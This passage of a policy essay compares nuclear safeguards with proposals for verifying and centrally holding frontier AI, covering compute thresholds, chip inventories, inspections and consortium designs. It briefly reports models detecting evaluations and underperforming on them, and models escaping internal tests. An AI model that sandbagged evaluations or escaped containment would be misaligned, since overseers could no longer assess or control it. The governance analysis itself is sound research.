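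The first is a database of published information. IAEA software searches news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media twice a day and tags what it finds by country and facility. Analysts then each spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding entries. A version for AI could collect model releases, patents, corporate disclosures and chip shipping records. Krawec rates it highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. WHO first heard of COVID-19 through public sources, so such a database could give useful early warning, though it would contain little about what a developer was doing privately.

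Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some countries tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about their trade in uranium ore concentrate. AI developers already publish "system cards" describing a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add incident reports and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. Krawec suggests they might do so to head off stricter laws. But a developer with something to hide can report less. The Additional Protocol, which is also voluntary, has the same weakness.

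Krawec's third tool is an itemized inventory. Nuclear plants must list all their material by type, quantity, form and location, and data centres could similarly list their chips, servers, memory and networking equipment. The lists would be confidential. Krawec rates this tool low because it needs an international authority that can compel companies to report, and none exists.

The easiest tools to set up are therefore the ones that depend most on what companies choose to reveal. Even if inventories were compulsory, inspectors would need to check for undeclared sites, since Iraq's declared fuel was all in order while it built its undeclared site at Tarmiya. AI inspectors might find such sites more easily than nuclear inspectors do, because a large data centre uses a lot of power and gives off heat that infrared sensors can detect. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari,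 2026) notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study has measured how often monitoring power use would raise a false alarm.

### Why a test cannot rule out a capability

An IAEA laboratory can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, and another laboratory can repeat the measurement. No comparable instrument exists for an AI model, so testers give the model tasks, such as planning the steps to make a dangerous virus, and see whether it succeeds.

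Success on a test proves that the model has the capability, but failure has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or a little extra training might bring it out. The testers may have phrased the task badly or left out a tool that a criminal would supply. The model may also have detected the test and performed below its ability. Rost writes that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the training records does not solve the problem.

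Repeating the test provides only limited assurance. If a model fails a task in all 300 independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its success rate on that task is below 1%. But software can make a million attempts, and a success rate just under 1% would then mean almost 10,000 successes. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test.

Nuclear inspectors face a version of this difficulty, since they cannot prove that a country has no secret plant. But they can be sure about the material they inspect, while an AI tester may be unsure even about the model they are testing.

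One response is to shift the burden of proof to developers. Belfield suggests that they might have to present a "safety case", a structured argument that a training run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do. This would give the agency more to examine, although most of the evidence would come from the developer itself. The agency would still issue cautious, inconclusive findings about many models, and politicians could treat the lack of a guarantee as an accusation, as happened with the IAEA's reports on Iran.

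### Could compute serve as the significant quantity?

Most regulators looking for something easier to measure have chosen compute, the computing power used to train a model. The European Union's AI law places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and Belfield describes 10²⁶ as an emerging standard. Inspectors would use the threshold as the IAEA uses its "significant quantity" of nuclear material, to judge how much is enough to worry about.

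An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take one chip about 2.9 million days, or 100,000 chips about 29 days. Inspectors who knew how many chips a site had, and for how long, could therefore calculate the most computation that anyone could have used for training there.

The supply of chips also favours this approach. Belfield reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive items on the main nuclear export-control list, whereas many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. These companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A basic register of chip owners would need reports from only six firms. Brundage thinks this concentration makes computing supply chains much easier to monitor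 than nuclear ones.

The threshold is the scheme's weak point. According to Ansari, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold soon covers many more models than intended. Some researchers have recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶. Developers might also stay under a threshold by splitting a training run between several providers, or by fine-tuning an existing model instead of training a new one.

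The amount of uranium needed for a bomb barely changes, so the IAEA can use the same figure for decades. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls about sixfold a year as methods improve, according to Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). At that rate, a threshold would have to drop tenfold every 15 months to keep catching equally capable models. A single threshold cannot do this and also rise over time, as Belfield wants, so that it covers only a few developers at the frontier.

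Belfield acknowledges that his plan assumes capability will keep depending mainly on ever larger training runs, and that the case for it would be much weaker otherwise. Sixfold yearly efficiency gains count against that assumption but don't refute it, because a developer with better methods can usually get further still with more chips. One argument for inspection is that, according to Ansari, the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent way of checking them.

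Models that anyone can download are a further problem, and Lehane expects them to come increasingly close to today's frontier. Once a developer has released a model's weights, no inspector can recover the copies. An agency could still inspect the data centre where the developer trains the model. But an agreement that left out even one strong developer might do little more than delay the spread of a dangerous capability.

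Compute is therefore a better guide to where somebody could train a dangerous model than to whether a particular model is dangerous. Even identifying possible training sites requires better equipment than inspectors have now. Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and found that those a treaty would need most were the least developed. Software can already distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. Meters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. If chip companies had started in April 2026, when Ansari's study came out, the meters would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034.

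### Inspecting the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have little experience of the inspections these plans require. Belfield thinks the agency he proposes would probably consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over American limits on chip exports and fears of Chinese espionage. China could then dismiss the agency's findings about it as partisan, as it can with those of the team of American allies and partners that now monitors sanctions on North Korea.

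The World Internet Conference, a forum based in China, praises the IAEA's mix of inspection and technical help in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), but calls for a system centred on the UN. The Chinese government has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports that China has ambitions to build an alternative set of institutions. A forum designed to be American-led would probably strengthen those ambitions. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it would have preserved an American lead.

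The destruction of the chemical arsenals is a more encouraging precedent. The United States and Russia admitted inspectors under rules that applied equally to both, for a purpose each had already accepted. Brundage thinks AI offers similar common ground, because hardly anyone wants systems to escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons. Rules limited to those dangers would have the best chance of being accepted, but they would leave out much of what the two governments fear from each other, such as a decisive military lead.

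Secrets would be harder to protect during AI inspections than in a nuclear plant. The few particles in a wipe sample from a glove box are worthless to a thief, but a model's weights are the entire product, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Companies, and governments that remember how the United States used UNSCOM, would have good reason to keep inspectors away from the weights. Belfield proposes inspecting only randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering. Remote checks could reveal even less. In one scheme, an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to a chip, and a late answer suggests that the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the computation itself. This resembles the pass-or-fail light for dismantled warheads, which the United States and Russia never used.

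Inspectors would also have little time to detect a violation, as they did in Iran by June 2025. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips that normally ran models for customers could switch to training and perform more than 10²⁶ operations within a month. If the dangerous model already existed, a company might need only to remove a safeguard or copy a file. Brundage thinks some important changes could take hours, minutes or seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows yet. Monthly visits would be too infrequent to catch such changes in time, so an agency would need continuous monitoring, perhaps with AI systems doing some of the auditing.

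If the agency detected a violation and reported it promptly, Belfield's chip agreement would have an advantage over the nuclear system, because exporting countries could stop sales without asking the Security Council. That would put pressure on countries that import their chips, but less on China, which already faces American export controls and is developing its own chips. Exporters might also make exceptions for friendly countries. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India, although it had never joined the NPT and had tested nuclear weapons.

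A finding against an American company would be the hardest to enforce. American firms design most of the advanced chips, and it is hard to imagine Taiwan or the Netherlands cutting off the United States, which they rely on for protection. Altman's forum has the same problem, because it would punish rule-breakers by withholding technology that American companies own. The US government could act if it chose to, and in June 2026 a Commerce Department order briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, according to SiliconANGLE. An international agency could give the US government evidence for such an order but could not issue one itself.

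## Could an international agency hold dangerous AI itself?

An agency that ran the most dangerous models itself could switch one off without asking a government to act, as an inspectorate would have to. Several proposals would give an international body that power, along with control of the kind of military advantage that governments have so far kept for themselves.

### What holding would mean

Holding an AI model could mean keeping its weights, operating the computers it runs on, deciding who may use it, or being the only body allowed to build such models. An agency could do some of these without the others. For example, a company could run the data centre while an agency controlled access to the model, much as a plant in Kazakhstan stores the IAEA's uranium.

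Holding a model's weights would achieve little by itself. Once the IAEA has a tonne of uranium, nobody else has it, but a developer that handed over its weights could keep a copy. Even if the developer deleted every copy, a rival could train an equivalent model. Only a monopoly on building such models would prevent that, and the agency would need inspectors to check that nobody else was training one. Any large training run elsewhere would be a violation, as with plants outside the international authority's control under the Baruch Plan.

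### The main designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the strictest version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. One highly secure laboratory would be the only place in the world allowed to train models using more than 10²⁴ computing operations. They argue that testing a finished model is too late because it may gain dangerous abilities during training, so somebody must monitor training and be able to stop it. The laboratory would first try to build provably safe models no more capable than existing ones, and would build more capable models only if it succeeded.

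Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether governments would agree to their proposal or what laws would enforce it. Their threshold of 10²⁴ operations would also be hard to police, because a cluster of 1,000 H100 chips could reach it in about a month. Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower the limit as training methods improve. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) would make the laboratory a later step. It considers a global project as one of the conditions for ending a treaty that restricts AI development. Governments would by then have some experience of checking one another's compliance.

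A "CERN for AI" would be less exclusive. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mainly European laboratory that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Its members, which might include Britain, Switzerland and Canada, would have ultimate control. American and Chinese companies would continue their own work, so the laboratory would be one more frontier developer. Belfield considers CERN a poor model because frontier AI has far more military value than particle physics and is much more likely to attract spies.

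Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) favors a satellite consortium as a model. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a worldwide communications network. Members invested in the network, paid for their use of it and received a return on their investment, while an American company managed the system. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted developing countries to see it as a shared project rather than an American one.

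A follow-up note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), applies the pattern to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban frontier training outside the project. Other countries, including China, could join. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would not be a founder, because including it might discourage China from joining. The note endorses the idea only tentatively.

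Belfield's US-led partnership resembles the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies share the cost and the United States has first access to the results. Allies would contribute money, chips, energy and researchers. Belfield thinks their involvement would force more discussion before risky decisions and make rivals less afraid of a surprise attack. He compares such a project with private and purely national ones, and ranks it first on legitimacy, safety and three other criteria, second on security, and last on feasibility.

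*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes leaving development to companies, regulated by governments, instead of a shared laboratory. It would encourage people and institutions in many countries to buy shares in those companies. That would be quicker to arrange, which matters if AGI is close. But shareholders would mainly share in the profits, and the host government could still take control of the company.

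### Why weights are harder to guard than uranium

Nuclear safeguards depend on measuring how much material is present, so an inspector with accurate scales can discover that 25 kg of uranium is missing. But a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The holder might learn of the theft only when somebody else started using the model, and could not recover the copies. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a thief could also remove the model's safeguards and redistribute it.

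*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a common scale that grades the security of model weights from one to five. Level three would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Level five could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and a laboratory holding the world's most powerful model would have to expect such operations. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached level three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that protection against the strongest states could take many years to build. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but their finding cannot rule out unnoticed thefts.

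Hausenloy and colleagues are more optimistic, pointing out that the United States kept the wartime Manhattan Project secret although some 130,000 people worked on it. The public didn't know about the project, but the Soviet Union did, through spies who included the physicist Klaus Fuchs. A multinational laboratory would have to trust people from many more countries. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest admitting many countries to the treaty but few to the most sensitive research.

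International agencies have little experience of guarding secrets this valuable. The IAEA could not safely store Libya's bomb drawings, and the OPCW needed Dutch help to stop Russian hackers. A laboratory would also have to contain the AI itself. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that models at both companies got out of internal tests.

Stolen weights are in some ways less useful to a thief than stolen uranium. Running a large model at scale takes many expensive chips, and a stolen model loses value as better ones appear. But if the agency had a monopoly, no better models would appear elsewhere, so a stolen copy would stay valuable for longer.

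### What it would cost

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its costs were therefore about $21 billion, or $227 million a day.

| | Budget for 2026 | How long it would cover OpenAI's costs |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, regular budget | €442 million (roughly $500 million) | Just over two days |
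| WHO, core budget | About $2.1 billion | Nine days |

The comparison is rough because OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of staff share awards, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界 (*OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026)), and an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. OpenAI also pays to run its models for customers, which a pure research laboratory would not have to do. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that their European laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, an amount OpenAI spends in five or six months.

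Governments could find such sums if they thought their security depended on it, but nothing in existing agencies' budgets suggests they would do so through annual dues. An international AI laboratory could instead charge customers, as Intelsat did for the use of its satellites. Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion in the same quarter covered all but $567 million of its operating costs. A laboratory with its own income would not depend on members paying on time, but it would have a company's reasons to release models quickly, which is one of the pressures the project is supposed to remove.

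### The government that hosts the computers

The government of whichever country hosted the computers could seize them, cut off their power or keep the agency's staff out. A treaty could bar the host from entering the site, but the agency would have no army to defend it. The host could use a seized AI model at once, unlike the IAEA's uranium in Kazakhstan.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. A small host would be less likely to use the model to dominate others, but it could not protect the site from a great power. It might also struggle to supply enough electricity. Belfield estimates that the largest training runs of 2030 could need five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, and Singapore imports nearly all its fuel.

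Belfield would put the computers in the United States, under the protection of its security services. That is probably the best defence against outside thieves, but it would give the allies almost no protection against the United States itself. If they objected or withdrew, the computers and the model weights would still be in the United States.

Forethought's 2026 note proposes safeguards against an American takeover. Half the computing power would be in founding countries other than the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding countries, so that unlocking them would require the agreement of two-thirds of those countries.

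These measures would help most if the host acted suddenly and without preparation. A shutdown switch would not stop a copy the host had already moved to its own computers. Dividing the weights protects a model in storage better than one in daily use, because the chips need the weights in usable form to run it. The note proposes dividing them only "if technically feasible".

Spreading the computers over several countries stops any one host from turning them all off, but each site that runs the full model is another place where it could be stolen. Belfield adds that training across distant sites is slower and harder to monitor. In one experiment he cites, a small model took about twice as long to train that way.

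### Too much power in one place

The most serious objection is that the agency might itself become the danger, even with good security and willing hosts. If it had the only AI system capable of winning a war or running an economy, no government could resist it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, but sufficiently capable AI could replace many of them.

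Voters would have very little influence over such a laboratory. They elect the governments that appoint its delegates, but each delegate might have one vote among dozens, and no election could remove the director. Governments could also put less pressure on the laboratory than they now put on agencies. If it sold its services, it would not need their dues, and a country that left would lose access to the model, which the laboratory would keep.

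Secrecy would make abuse harder to notice. Under the MAGIC proposal, researchers would work in separate compartments and could go to prison for disclosing classified information. Mistakes might also last longer without a rival laboratory to expose them. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety.

One powerful member government seems more likely than the laboratory's staff to take control of the project and use it against the other members, given how often governments have used agencies for their own purposes. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a project run by the US government alone, warns that a careless project could damage national security more than having no project.

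Supporters reply that a few companies already hold the most capable models, and voters did not choose those companies either. *Taking control* (2023) argues that a single international project would end the race between companies and bring AI under democratic oversight. Forethought thinks an international project would restrain any one country better than an American government project would, but would concentrate power more than regulated private companies do. The objection is therefore strong if the alternative is several companies that can still check one another, and much weaker if it is a monopoly run by one government.

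The proposed safeguards have very uneven records:

| Safeguard | Closest working precedent | What the precedent did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted voting, with larger majorities for major decisions | Intelsat | Control of a decisive military technology |
| Several sites | Urenco's enrichment plants in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany | Rivals as partners |
| Limited mandate | CERN, which may do no military work | A forbidden use that members badly want |
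| Split keys | American missiles in Britain, 1959–63 | Seizure by the country that held the weapon |

Weighted voting has the best record. The United States began with 60.1% of Intelsat's votes, but important decisions also needed support from other members holding at least 8.5% of the total vote, and usually 12.5%. The United States had promised at the start to renegotiate, and in 1973 it gave up its majority on schedule by accepting a cap of 40%. But armed forces had their own satellites, so giving up the majority did not put US security at risk.

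Forethought's proposed AI project would give the United States 52% of the shares, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the nine founders, so any four allies could block one. Without the founders' consent requirement, the United States could end up making major decisions alone. Companies may buy shares but cannot vote, so if they bought the whole 23% set aside for later investors, the United States would have just over two-thirds of the remaining votes.

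A limited mandate would be hard to enforce, because the same model can design a medicine or plan a cyberattack. Split keys could in principle stop a member from running the model alone, regardless of the voting rules. Launching the Thor missiles that the United States stationed in Britain required a British and an American officer to turn separate keys, but the Americans kept custody of the warheads. For AI, the equivalent would be chips that start a training run only after every partner has approved it by cryptographic signature, which Belfield says engineers still have to develop.
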